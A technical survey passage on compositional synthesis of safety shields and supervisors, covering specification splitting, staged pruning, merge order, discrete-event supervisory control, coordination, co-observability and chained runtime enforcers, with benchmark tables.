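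The first condition ensures that only one part sets each output, so the controllers can run side by side without contradicting each other. If one part is unrealizable, the environment can defeat the whole specification by playing against that part and setting all other inputs arbitrarily. Component shields cannot conflict either, because any outputs one allows can be combined with any outputs another allows.

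A conjunction meets the second condition automatically, so the program only has to group the outputs. It builds a graph with one node per output and connects two outputs if they occur in the same conjunct. Each connected group of outputs, with all the conjuncts that mention them, becomes one part. For example, F o₁ ∧ G(i → F o₂) splits into two parts. If "and" is replaced with "or", the formula can't be split, because either output may then behave in any way as long as the other satisfies its side of the formula.

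One shared conjunct is enough to prevent a split. A rule that two valves must never be open together puts both valves in one group, and a chain of such rules can put every valve in a plant in the same group. Physics can also link outputs. Even if no requirement mentions two of a drone's motors together, both motors change its altitude. If an engineer writes the drone's dynamics into the specification as assumptions about its altitude sensor, those assumptions mention both motors and keep them in one group. Splitting by outputs is therefore less useful for shields on physical systems than for digital circuits, whose specifications often describe signals without modeling a physical system.

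Finkbeiner and colleagues tested the method on 346 benchmarks from SYNTCOMP, the competition for synthesis tools. The analysis took less than 26 milliseconds on each benchmark and split 39 of them. On those 39, with a limit of one hour, splitting let BoSy solve nine more benchmarks and Strix five more. BoSy also became much faster on another twelve, and Strix on another nine. The table gives some of the tools' times in seconds. The time for a split benchmark is the sum of the times for its parts, as if one machine had solved them in sequence.

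| Benchmark | Parts | BoSy, whole | BoSy, split | Strix, whole | Strix, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpitboard | 8 | 1,526 | 2.1 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| Radarboard | 11 | over 3,600 | 3.0 | 127 | 11.0 |
| Gamelogic | 4 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 1,062 | 25.3 |
| Buffer with three receivers | 3 | over 3,600 | 27.1 | over 3,600 | 320 |
| Shift, 8 parts | 8 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Shift, 12 parts | 12 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 5.4 |

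On the shift benchmarks with eight parts, starting the solver eight times took more time than splitting saved. With ten parts, both tools were still slower than without splitting, and with twelve, both were slightly faster.

### Assumptions that tie the parts together

Many specifications have the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the controller meets these guarantees". To obtain a conjunction, the program writes one implication per guarantee and copies every assumption into each. The copies make the formulas longer, and an assumption that contains an output links that output to every guarantee. Deleting the assumptions that a guarantee doesn't seem to need would shorten the formulas and could remove some of these links.

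Filiot and colleagues delete any assumption that shares no variables with the guarantee. Deleting an assumption can only make the requirement stricter, so any controller they find also satisfies the original specification. The deletion often helps considerably. In the example where splitting had raised the time from 7.1 to 10.3 seconds, deleting assumptions reduced it to 1.6 seconds.

However, the stricter requirements may be impossible to satisfy together. One of their examples assumes that requests keep arriving. The controller must issue infinitely many grants, but may issue one only in the step after a request. Without the assumption, the first guarantee requires the controller to keep issuing grants even when no requests come. The controller can never tell whether requests have stopped for good, so it can neither keep issuing grants nor stop without risking a violation. One of the Lily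 examples also became unrealizable in this way.

Finkbeiner and colleagues give conditions under which deleting an assumption preserves realizability. The assumption must share no variables with the guarantee or the remaining assumptions, and the controller must not be able to falsify it. The second condition matters for F(i₁ ∧ o₁) → G(i₂ ∧ o₂), whose two sides have no variable in common. The controller can satisfy this formula by never setting o₁, which keeps the assumption false. Without the assumption, the controller would have to keep i₂ true forever, but the environment controls i₂.

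Other conjuncts can link an implication's assumption to its guarantee even when the two share no variables. One of Finkbeiner and colleagues' examples amounts to three rules for two pumps and a sensor: the pumps never run together, pump 1 runs exactly when the sensor is off, and pump 2 runs all the time if the sensor is on all the time. A controller can satisfy all three by running pump 2 exactly when the sensor is on. If the program deletes the assumption from the third rule, pump 2 must always run, and the rules conflict as soon as the sensor goes off. The program must therefore also check that the assumption shares no variables with the other conjuncts.

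### Pruning and shrinking between merges

If every conjunct is already a safety requirement, no cap is needed. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2017) shows that synthesis is much simpler for Safety LTL, a fragment whose formulas negate only basic propositions and do not use the operator "until", which demands that something eventually happens. *Compositional Safety LTL Synthesis* (Bansal, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) extends this work to long conjunctions.

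The tool Gelato negates each conjunct and builds an automaton that accepts the finite runs violating the conjunct. It swaps acceptance and rejection to get a safety automaton, then solves a game on it. It then prunes the automaton, minimizes it, and merges it with the next one, minimizing the result again after each merge. Earlier methods that kept the automata as separate factors of one large product could not shrink the product in this way.

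Gelato can prune in two ways. The state-based version merges all losing states into one. The strategy-based version also deletes every transition that the most permissive shield would never use. Suppose an action is safe in calm weather but causes a crash in wind. The state-based version keeps the transition for calm weather, although no safe controller would take the action. The strategy-based version deletes it, which may allow more states to merge.

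Bansal and colleagues compared Gelato with a monolithic version and with Strix. Gelato solved a notable number of instances that no other approach solved, and it scaled much better than existing Safety LTL techniques on conjunctions of increasing length. It also stops as soon as it finds one conjunct unrealizable, because the whole specification is then unrealizable too.

*A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends staged pruning beyond safety to LTLf, a version of LTL for tasks that end after finitely many steps. The program can still delete every state from which the controller can no longer guarantee one of the conjuncts. But staying among the remaining states does not ensure that the task finishes, so the program must also solve a reachability game on the merged automaton.

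Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel, in *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025), split the model of the controlled system instead of the specification. They compute maximally permissive safe controllers for groups of components and hide events that matter only within a group. Hiding events can introduce loops that the controller cannot prevent, which the algorithm must handle separately to stay correct for liveness goals. With the same solver, which lists states explicitly, the method handled problems up to 1,000 times larger than the monolithic approach did. With solvers that represent sets of states symbolically, it was only sometimes better.

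### The order of merging

The order in which a program merges conjuncts can greatly affect the computing time, but it doesn't change the final shield because the product of the games is the same in any order. Filiot and colleagues tried merging the parts of the buffer controller all at once, along a binary tree, and in groups that the user specified. The times below are in seconds and cover only the solving.

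| Receivers | All at once | Binary tree | User's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 36.3 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 154 | 266 | 70 |
| 7 | 2,311 | timed out | 1,651 |

The binary tree was slowest at every size, so merging in small steps does not by itself save time. Speed probably depends on how many positions each merge deletes. Suppose three requirements have 1,000 winning positions each. Merging two that control different actuators gives a million positions and deletes none. Merging two that compete for one actuator also starts with up to a million, but may delete most of them before the third requirement multiplies the rest. An engineer who knows which requirements compete can therefore often choose a better order than a fixed rule would give. For two senders and two receivers, the user's groups paired the requirements for each sender with those for one receiver.

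Li and colleagues compare two ways to carry out a merge. The individual version solves and minimizes both parts before combining them. The incremental version uses the result for the first part to guide the search through the second, so it never builds states of the second part that the first has already made irrelevant. The incremental version solved slightly more instances and is attractive when the second part is too large to build separately, but the individual version is attractive when minimization shrinks both parts a lot.

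### Adding requirements level by level

Some requirements have a natural order, based on how much history they depend on. A car's speed depends on its last two positions, its acceleration on the last three, and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, on the last four. A game for a jerk limit therefore has to store short histories of positions, which Cano and colleagues call windows. A grid with 441 cells has 441 windows of length one and nearly 38 billion of length four, although the car's limited range of movement rules out most of the longer ones.

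Cano and colleagues start with collision avoidance, then add the speed limit, the acceleration limit and so on. A window can be winning at one level only if dropping its oldest position leaves a window that was winning at the previous level. An action can be safe only if the previous level allowed it. At each level, the program therefore builds only windows that extend winning windows from the previous level, and considers only the actions allowed there.

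The final shield provably allows exactly the same actions as one computed directly for all the limits together. The proof requires each level to include the requirements of the levels below. Any conjunction meets this condition if the engineer adds its limits in order of how much history they need. At the start of a run there are too few positions to fill a window, so the program computes the allowed actions for those first steps separately. In the worst case, no level removes anything, and the method does the same work as direct synthesis plus some overhead.

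The experiments used ten settings in which the environment disturbs the car's movement on a two-dimensional grid, with a 60-second limit for every method. Level-by-level synthesis was faster than direct synthesis on seven settings, including one that only it could solve. It was slower on two, and neither method finished the remaining one. On the large setting that took direct synthesis 48 seconds, level-by-level synthesis took 19 seconds and less than half the memory, because each of the two pruning steps removed almost 90% of the states. On both settings where it was slower, the first pruning step removed nothing. One of them took 6.5 seconds instead of 5.4, even though the last pruning step removed 59% of the states, presumably because the pruning came too late to make up for the time spent on the earlier levels.

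### Signs that a specification will split well

It makes sense to check the graph of shared outputs first, since drawing it takes milliseconds. If the graph has several separate groups, the parts can be solved separately. If it has only one, the requirements may still be separable, because the graph depends on how the formula is written. Finkbeiner and colleagues also developed an exact test that works on automata. It split 43 benchmarks, of which the quick method could split only 22, but it timed out on 79 after an hour each. It also proved that 90 of the 207 benchmarks with more than one output are indivisible, so rewriting those formulas would not have helped.

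If the requirements share outputs, an engineer can next solve two or three of the component games to measure how many states this deletes before committing to a method. Requirements that rule out large regions by themselves, such as a tight speed limit, are good candidates for early merging. Requirements that are almost always easy to satisfy separately and become difficult only in combination are poor candidates, because nearly all the work remains for the joint game. In the printer example, serving each user separately is trivial, and the only lost position appears in the product.

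Whether splitting helps also depends on where a monolithic tool fails. If the tool cannot translate the formula into an automaton, splitting may make the translation possible, as it did for the buffer controller. If it builds the game quickly but runs out of memory while solving it, splitting helps only to the extent that the component games prune the product. For the buffer controller with seven receivers, solving the games still took nearly 90% of the total time, even with the best merge order.

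Long lists of assumptions are a warning sign, particularly if the assumptions mention outputs. If a tool reports that a specification is unrealizable after someone deleted assumptions, the next step is to restore them before changing any guarantee. If the monolithic solver finishes in a few seconds, splitting the specification is likely to gain little and may well take longer.

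## Modular and decentralized supervisors for discrete-event systems

Control engineers were dividing safety controllers into smaller ones in the 1980s, long before they were called shields. They modelled factories, communication protocols and automated vehicles as discrete-event systems, which change state only when an event occurs, such as "machine breaks down" or "part arrives". *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), by Ramadge and Wonham, surveys supervisory control, the theory they founded. The theory includes an exact test for whether separately designed controllers conflict. Later work proved that, for controllers that observe only part of the system, some questions have no general algorithm.

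### Plants, events and supervisors

The plant is the uncontrolled system, modelled as an automaton that generates sequences of events. A language is a set of such sequences, and $L$ is the set of all sequences the plant can generate. After each event, a supervisor determines which events may come next. It can disable controllable events but must always allow uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown or a lost data packet.

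A supervisor can prevent events but cannot force them. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a coffee machine. The customer's button is uncontrollable, while grinding, brewing and pouring are controllable. The rules permit two recipes, either one grind and two brews or two grinds and three brews. After the first grind, the supervisor therefore enables both "grind" and "brew", and the machine picks one. Masking works in much the same way, but the learning agent picks the action. A shield that replaces actions goes further than a supervisor because it forces the replacement.

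Let $K$ be the language of desired behaviour, $\overline{K}$ the set of all beginnings of sequences in $K$, and $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events. $K$ is controllable if

$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

In words, if the plant has stayed within $K$ so far, no uncontrollable event that is currently possible can take it outside $K$. Requiring this for every such event plays the same role as letting the environment choose the worst successor in a safety game. To turn a shield's model into a plant, one can split each step into a controllable event for the action and an uncontrollable event for its outcome. For the cart on the ramp, these would be "brake" followed by "holds" or "slips".

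Engineers also mark the states in which a task is complete, such as those where all machines are idle. A supervisor is nonblocking if the supervised plant can get from every reachable state to a marked one. This rules out deadlock in an unmarked state, where no event is possible, and livelock, where events keep occurring but the plant can no longer complete a task.

Nonblocking is weaker than liveness because it requires only that a path to a marked state exist, not that the plant take it. The office robot that paces the corridor forever satisfies it, as long as the robot could still reach a marked state. An advantage of the weaker condition, which Ehlers and colleagues prove, is that if any safe nonblocking supervisor exists, there is a unique most permissive one. Reactive synthesis does not guarantee this in general.

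A program computes the supervisor by working backwards as in a safety game, but it also deletes states with no remaining path to a marked state. These deletions can make more states unsafe, so the program alternates between the two steps. With a plant of $m$ states and a requirement automaton of $n$ states, Ramadge and Wonham's version needs at most $mn$ rounds.

Ehlers and colleagues also reduce this problem to reactive synthesis. The synthesis problem must include a plant model and ask for the most permissive solution. An LTL formula alone is not enough, because it constrains each run separately, while nonblocking depends on what else the plant could have done. The reduction covers a single supervisor that observes every event, so it doesn't show how to split that supervisor into several. Schmuck (2019) reports a related formal link for systems that run forever.

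### The nonconflict test

Modular control computes one supervisor for each requirement and lets an event occur only if all of them enable it, just as one would intersect shields. Two languages are nonconflicting if

$$\overline{K_1 \cap K_2} = \overline{K_1} \cap \overline{K_2}.$$

The left side is always contained in the right. Equality fails if some sequence can be completed to satisfy $K_1$ and can be completed to satisfy $K_2$, but no single completion satisfies both.

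Write $K^\uparrow$ for the largest controllable part of $K$. Ramadge and Wonham state that if $K_1^\uparrow$ and $K_2^\uparrow$ are nonconflicting, then

$$K_1^\uparrow \cap K_2^\uparrow = (K_1 \cap K_2)^\uparrow.$$

The separate supervisors then permit exactly what a monolithic supervisor would permit. In one example, two machines feed a buffer and a third takes parts from it, subject to rules about the buffer's capacity and the order of repairs. The monolithic supervisor has 96 states and 302 transitions, but a few small automata achieve the same control. One of them counts the empty slots in the buffer, subtracts the number of feeding machines at work, and stops those machines from starting another part when the result is zero. It has to act before a part is started because the machine will then deliver that part whether or not there is room.

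The test can fail, for example, when a drill and a press share two tools, a clamp and a robot arm. The drill takes the clamp and then the arm, while the press takes them in the opposite order. Each machine returns both tools when it finishes. One requirement is that the two machines never hold the clamp at the same time, and the other is that they never hold the arm at the same time. The only marked state is the one with both machines idle.

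| Events so far | Clamp supervisor enables | Arm supervisor enables | Both enable |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | drill takes clamp, press takes arm | drill takes clamp, press takes arm | drill takes clamp, press takes arm |
| drill takes clamp | drill takes arm, press takes arm | drill takes arm, press takes arm | drill takes arm, press takes arm |
| drill takes clamp, press takes arm | drill takes arm | press takes clamp | nothing |

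Under the clamp rule alone, the drill could also take the arm, finish, and free the clamp for the press. Under the arm rule alone, the press could finish first. The sequence in the last row therefore belongs to both $\overline{K_1}$ and $\overline{K_2}$, but it has no completion in $K_1 \cap K_2$. Each supervisor keeps seven of the plant's nine states, and both keep the same six of these, including the deadlock. The monolithic supervisor removes the deadlock and keeps the other five shared states, so only one machine runs at a time.

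### Why safety requirements always pass

A pure safety requirement is a prefix-closed language, because every prefix of a safe sequence is also safe. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are prefix-closed, both sides of the equation equal $K_1 \cap K_2$, so they always pass the test. The drill and the press also pass if every state is marked. They still stop forever with one tool each, but the sequence that led there now counts as a completed task.

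That may be acceptable in a factory, where a stopped machine is often safe. But a shield has to leave its controller at least one action at every step. If an engineer marks every state because the requirements are only about safety, a standard nonconflict tool will pass the component shields, even for the drone at the ridge. Marking only the idle state exposes the deadlock between the drill and the press, but it also requires that the machines can always return to idle, which the safety rules do not require.

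Infinite sequences give a test that fits shields better. Ramadge and Wonham extend their theory to plants that run forever, where nonblocking means that every finite sequence can continue as an acceptable infinite one. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sets of infinite runs that satisfy the two requirements, and let $\mathrm{pr}(B)$ be the set of finite beginnings of runs in $B$. The shield version of the test is then

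$$\mathrm{pr}(B_1 \cap B_2) = \mathrm{pr}(B_1) \cap \mathrm{pr}(B_2).$$

The drill and the press fail this test because, after the last row of the table, each rule alone allows the plant to run forever, but the two together allow nothing. Avni and colleagues assume the same condition when they assume that requirements are mutually safety-closed.

### Adding a coordinator

If two supervisors conflict, an engineer can add a third, called a coordinator, solely to prevent the conflict. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak et al., 2020) describes this as the standard remedy and notes that the result can be as permissive as a monolithic supervisor. For the drill and the press, a coordinator with three states ("free", "drill running" and "press running") is enough. While one machine is running, the coordinator stops the other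 from taking its first tool.

*Coordination control* computes the coordinator from a reduced model, because using the full joint plant would defeat the purpose of splitting. The engineer chooses a set of events that includes every event the components share. *A Note on Relative Observability in Coordination Control* (2014) gives one construction, which erases all events outside this set from each component and combines what is left. In the example, it's enough to keep the events in which each machine takes its first tool and finishes. Each machine then has two states, idle and busy, and the coordinator's model has four states instead of nine.

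Each component also gets its own supervisor, which observes that component's events and the coordinator's. This works only if one can reconstruct the requirement from its projections onto the sets of events that the supervisors observe. Otherwise, the coordinator needs more events. In the worst case it needs all of them, and its model must cover the whole plant.

The requirement must also be conditionally controllable, a property that *Maximally Permissive Coordination Supervisory Control* (2014) defines in stages. First, the projection of the requirement onto the coordinator's events must be controllable for the coordinator's model. Then the projection for each of the two components must be controllable for that component, given what the coordinator already permits.

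The staged version can be less permissive than a monolithic supervisor unless the projections meet further conditions. *Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems Revisited* (2013) shows that a requirement that splits in this way and is conditionally controllable is also controllable for the whole plant, but the converse can fail. Komenda, Masopust and van Schuppen (2012), in *On Algorithms and Extensions of Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, give a procedure for computing a coordinator that prevents blocking. Their later framework, *A Relaxed Framework for Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2015), can always compute a conditionally controllable part of the requirement, without the restrictions that earlier versions needed.

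### Shrinking the plant before synthesis

Abstraction makes the plant model itself smaller. If a requirement involves only a few events, much of the plant's detail may be irrelevant to it. Schmidt, Marchand and Gaudin (2006), in *Modular and Decentralized Supervisory Control of Concurrent Discrete Event Systems*, reduce the plant to the events in the specification and synthesize supervisors from the reduced model.

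Compositional synthesis, which Mohajerani, Malik and Fabian developed for modular nonblocking supervisors in 2014, does this in steps. A program combines a few components, hides the events that no other component uses, and replaces the result with a smaller automaton that leads to the same final supervisor. It keeps any restriction it has found as a partial supervisor, then adds the next component. Gagliardi and colleagues' method in the previous section follows the same pattern. *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019) applies the pattern to editing a system's output so that an observer cannot infer a secret.

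The smaller automaton has to preserve more than the visible sequences of events. Suppose the drill can break down permanently while it works, and the abstraction merges "working" and "broken" into "busy". A busy drill can always finish in the reduced model, so the supervisor lets it take the arm. But the real drill may break down while holding the arm, and then the press can never finish either.

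### A production line and a road tunnel

Goorden and colleagues found that some industrial plants need very little synthesis. They studied models whose components share no events and whose requirements each allow an event only under a given condition, such as "the barrier may close only while the traffic light is red". They drew a graph with an arrow from each component to the components named in the conditions on its events.

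If the graph has no cycles and the models satisfy some simple format rules, synthesis is unnecessary because the requirements already form a nonblocking and most permissive supervisor. A component at the end of a chain depends on nothing, so it can always move to any of its states. A component that depends on it can wait until its own condition holds, and so on up the chain.

Cycles can cause deadlock. Suppose the barrier may rise only while the light is green, and the light may turn green only while the barrier is up. Once the barrier is down and the light is red, neither can change. The program therefore has to run synthesis on the components in cycles and on any others that depend on them. Separate supervisors for two cycles can still block each other if both cycles involve the same component. In one of Goorden and colleagues' examples, the shared component has two exits, and each supervisor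 disables a different one. They solve this by merging cycles that share a component before synthesis.

The method was tested on a training production line with six workstations and on the Eerste Heinenoord Tunnel near Rotterdam, where the supervisor coordinates barriers, lighting, ventilation and emergency sensors.

| | Production line | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Component models | 75 | 492 |
| Requirements | 214 | 1,668 |
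| States of the uncontrolled plant | 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.87 × 10²²⁶ |
| Monolithic synthesis | 370 seconds | not possible |
| Problems left after the graph analysis | five, with 4 to 512 states | one, with 1.48 × 10⁸⁷ states |
| Synthesis after the analysis | under 1 second each | 19.4 seconds |

The tunnel's five cycles merged into a single group, so the method didn't really split the problem. It did remove about two thirds of the component models, and a monolithic tool could then solve the rest. On the production line, the synthesized supervisors added no restrictions beyond the requirements the engineers had written.

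Other methods did worse on the full tunnel model. Multilevel synthesis, which arranges supervisors in a hierarchy, took about 220 seconds, but this did not include a check for conflicts between the supervisors. Two tools ran out of memory during that check, and compositional synthesis also ran out of memory. The limit was 4 gigabytes, so more memory might have been enough. Still, published synthesis times for split controllers can be misleading if they leave out the conflict check, which may need more computation than the synthesis. Goorden and colleagues report that models of Dutch waterway locks and movable bridges also satisfy their rules, but these are loosely coupled systems with a standard style of requirement. A platoon of cars, whose distances all affect one another, would probably gain much less.

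### Supervisors that observe different events

So far every supervisor has observed every event, but in a large plant a supervisor may receive signals only from nearby sensors. It must then make the same decision after any two event sequences it cannot distinguish. Ramadge and Wonham note that a unique most permissive supervisor may then no longer exist. One way to recover a unique best solution is to impose normality, which means that the observed events always suffice to determine whether the plant has kept to the requirement. This rules out some behaviour that would otherwise be permitted.

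*Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) considers several such supervisors with one global requirement $K$. Suppose any supervisor that controls an event can veto it. The requirement is co-observable if, whenever an event $\sigma$ would break it after a sequence $s$, at least one supervisor that controls $\sigma$ can safely veto it, meaning that $K$ does not permit $\sigma$ after any sequence that looks the same as $s$ to that supervisor. If $K$ is prefix-closed, supervisors that together enforce exactly $K$ exist if and only if $K$ is controllable and co-observable.

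As an example, suppose a pump has two inlet valves, each with its own supervisor. Each supervisor observes only its own valve, and both can veto the event "start pump". The valves may shut at any time. The table compares two possible rules for the pump.

| Shut valves | Supervisor 1 observes | Supervisor 2 observes | If the pump needs both inlets | If the pump needs one inlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
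| none | nothing | nothing | may start | may start |
| valve 1 | valve 1 shut | nothing | must not start | may start |
| valve 2 | nothing | valve 2 shut | must not start | may start |
| both | valve 1 shut | valve 2 shut | must not start | must not start |

If the pump needs both inlets open, the requirement is co-observable, because a supervisor that observes its own valve shut can veto the start without knowing the state of the other valve. If the pump needs only one inlet open, the requirement is not co-observable. Supervisor 1 cannot distinguish the case where both valves are shut, in which the pump must not start, from the case where only valve 1 is shut, in which it may. Supervisor 2 has the same problem with valve 2. Neither supervisor can therefore veto the forbidden start without also blocking a permitted one.

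One supervisor could veto the start whenever its own valve is shut, which is safe but also blocks some permitted starts. Either supervisor could do this, and neither choice is better, as with the two agents in the first section who must not both move. With communication, supervisor 1 could also learn when valve 2 shuts and veto only the dangerous starts. Komenda and Masopust discuss this approach in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control* and note that some decentralized problems have no solution without communication.

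Changing how the system combines the decisions can also help. Suppose the pump may start if at least one supervisor enables it, and each supervisor enables it while its own valve is open. The pump can then start exactly when at least one inlet is open. This arrangement fails for the pump that needs both inlets, because one of the supervisors has to enable the start when both valves are open, and it will still do so after the other valve has shut. Intersecting the lists of several shields corresponds to the veto arrangement, so it suits requirements in which each danger is visible to at least one shield.

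A program can test co-observability without trying out supervisors. For two supervisors, it runs three copies of the requirement automaton next to the plant. One copy follows the actual events, and each of the others follows a sequence that looks the same to one supervisor. The program searches for a point where an event is forbidden in the first copy but permitted in the other two. According to lecture notes by Schmidt, the running time grows with the cube of the requirement's size times the plant's size, so a requirement with 100 states and a plant with 1,000 can give a billion combinations. Each further supervisor adds another copy. Yin (2026) states in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* that the test takes polynomial time in the size of the plant but is PSPACE-hard in the number of agents, so an efficient method for many agents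 is unlikely.

### Questions no algorithm can answer

Co-observability determines whether local supervisors can enforce exactly $K$. If they can't, an engineer would usually accept stricter supervisors that keep the plant within $K$. Deciding whether such supervisors exist is easy if the plant may halt, because one only has to check the supervisors that disable everything they can. If the supervised plant must also be nonblocking, the problem is undecidable, as Komenda and Masopust recount.

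Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, proved a similar result about joint observability, in which each observer records its own events and someone later compares the complete records. The combined records may not determine the order of events, because they don't show how different observers' events interleaved. The problem is to decide whether the records always determine if the run belonged to $K$. This is decidable with one observer and undecidable with two or more. *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (2022) transfers this result to control problems, but only if the system may combine the local decisions in any way.

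Undecidability does not require unlimited records. In Yin's setting, each of two observers sends a single bit, and a central unit outputs 1 exactly when the bits differ. It is also undecidable whether the observers can choose their bits so that the output always identifies the runs in $K$.

The proof uses the old problem of deciding whether given rules for replacing parts of a word can turn a word α into a word β. Yin constructs a plant that shows each observer a word. Sometimes both observers get the same word and the output must be 0, so they must assign the same bit to each word. Sometimes the two words differ by one replacement and the output must also be 0, so a replacement never changes a word's bit. In one case the observers get α and β and the output must be 1, so α and β need different bits. Suitable bits exist exactly when the rules cannot turn α into β, and no algorithm can decide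 that for all sets of rules.

| Question | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Can supervisors with a veto enforce exactly $K$? | yes |
| Can supervisors enforce exactly $K$ if one of them is enough to enable an event? | yes |
| Can supervisors with a veto keep a nonblocking plant inside $K$? | no |
| Do the complete records of two observers determine whether a run is in $K$? | no |
| Can two observers determine it with one bit each, if the output shows only whether the bits differ? | no |
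| Can at least one observer always determine it alone? | yes |

The last row comes from *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021), which adds that finite-state observers exist in this case, although computing them probably takes more than polynomial time.

These results rule out an algorithm that works for every plant, but a particular plant may still be easy. Yin's proof also places no limit on each observer's memory. If an engineer caps the number of memory states in each supervisor, only finitely many candidates remain, and a program can in principle check them all. A failed search shows only that no suitable supervisors exist within that cap.

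Partial observation complicates modular control in a similar way. Komenda and Masopust (2023), in *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation*, showed that local supervisors that enforce normality are together as permissive as a global one if the system satisfies a condition called modified observation consistency. Nobody knew whether an algorithm could check this condition until Miao, Komenda and colleagues, in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, proved that none can, even for systems with only five events. Engineers can instead require every event shared between components to be observable, which is stricter but easy to check. Komenda and Masopust applied their results to the patient table of an MRI scanner.

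## Chaining runtime enforcers for several properties

Engineers compute shields and supervisors from a model of the system, but a runtime enforcer needs only the property it enforces. It reads the events that pass between the program and its environment and changes them when they would violate the property. Engineers can therefore add an enforcer to software whose code they can't see, even if nobody has modelled its environment.

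Without a model, however, an enforcer can't predict which state an event will lead to. The shield for the cart on the loading platform blocks "forward" on the floor because the model shows a ramp ahead. An enforcer for the property "the cart never falls" would detect a fall only after it happened, so the engineer has to state the property in terms of events that the enforcer can change, such as "never send 'forward' twice in a row". This rule keeps a cart that starts at the dock off the ramp, but someone has to work out where the ramp is before writing it.

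### What an enforcer has to guarantee

*Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (Pinisetty, Pradhan, Roop and colleagues, 2022) studies enforcers that can hold events back but cannot insert, reorder or replace them. A property $\varphi$ is a regular set of finite event sequences, meaning that a finite automaton can recognize it. $E_\varphi(\sigma)$ is the full sequence that the enforcer for $\varphi$ has released after receiving the sequence $\sigma$.

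The enforcer must meet three conditions. Soundness means $E_\varphi(\sigma)$ is either empty or in $\varphi$. Transparency means $E_\varphi(\sigma)$ is a prefix of $\sigma$, and $E_\varphi(\sigma) = \sigma$ whenever $\sigma$ is in $\varphi$. Monotonicity means that if $\sigma$ is a prefix of $\sigma'$, then $E_\varphi(\sigma)$ is a prefix of $E_\varphi(\sigma')$. This last condition is needed because the enforcer can't take back events it has released.

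Only one enforcer meets all three conditions. Let $\tau$ be the longest prefix of $\sigma$ that satisfies $\varphi$. Transparency requires the enforcer to release all of $\tau$ when it has received exactly $\tau$, and monotonicity prevents it from retracting any of that output later. Soundness prevents it from releasing more, because no prefix longer than $\tau$ satisfies $\varphi$. The enforcer therefore releases the longest acceptable prefix, or nothing if there is none. In practice, it stores incoming events in a buffer and releases them whenever the automaton reaches an accepting state. If every payment must come with a receipt, the enforcer holds "payment" until "receipt" arrives and then releases both.

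Such an enforcer can always withhold every event. Suppose one property allows only sequences of even length and another only sequences of odd length. No sequence satisfies both, so an enforcer for their conjunction never releases any of the program's events, but it is still sound. Conflicting component shields, by contrast, leave the controller with no allowed action.

### Serial and parallel combinations

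Enforcers for two properties can run in series, where one reads what the other releases, or in parallel, where both read the original input and a small extra component combines their outputs. *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* considers two ways to combine the outputs. Both outputs are prefixes of the same input, so the component can release the shorter one, or it can release new events only when the two outputs are equal. A combination is correct if it always releases the same events as $E_{\varphi_1 \cap \varphi_2}$, the monolithic enforcer for the conjunction.

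Suppose one property allows only outputs of even length, and another allows only outputs whose length is divisible by three. The pairs enforcer releases events two at a time, and the triples enforcer releases them three at a time. The table shows how many events each arrangement has released in total.

| Events received | Pairs enforcer alone | Triples enforcer alone | Pairs, then triples | Shorter output | Equal outputs only |
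|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The serial chain fails at the fourth event, when the pairs enforcer releases all four events and the triples enforcer passes on only three, which is an odd number. Reversing the chain moves the failure to the third event, when the triples enforcer releases three events and the pairs enforcer passes on only two. Releasing the shorter of the two enforcers' outputs breaks the triples property at the third event and the pairs property at the fourth. Only the rule that waits for equal outputs correctly releases nothing until six events have arrived.

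Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues prove that this rule is correct for any two regular properties. An enforcer releases its whole input exactly when that input satisfies its property, so both enforcers release everything at the same moment only if the input satisfies both properties. This also suggests a simple implementation, in which each component only checks whether the input so far satisfies its property, and one shared buffer empties when every check succeeds.

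The other two arrangements work for some classes of properties. A co-safety property is one that, once satisfied, stays satisfied whatever follows, such as "someone has logged in".

| Properties | Serial chain | Shorter output | Equal outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| two safety properties | correct in either order | correct | correct |
| two co-safety properties | correct in either order | correct | correct |
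| a safety property and any regular property | correct if the safety enforcer comes first | can fail | correct |
| any two regular properties | can fail | can fail | correct |

The failure does not occur with safety properties, because they are prefix-closed and a later enforcer in the chain can only cut its input short. Co-safety enforcers also avoid it, since they release nothing until the property holds and everything from then on, and so never cut a sequence in the middle.

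The order matters when only one of the properties is a safety property. Suppose the output must have even length and contain at most three events. If the pairs enforcer runs first, it releases four events and the length limit cuts them to three, which is odd. If the length limit runs first, it passes on three events and the pairs enforcer releases two, which satisfies both properties.

Designing the later enforcer to use the earlier property doesn't fix a chain that fails. A predictive enforcer is given a property that its complete input will satisfy, and it may release events early if every possible continuation will also satisfy the property it enforces. Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues prove that a predictive enforcer placed second in a chain releases exactly the same events as an ordinary one. The first enforcer's output already satisfies the first property, so the stream might end there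 and no further events are guaranteed.

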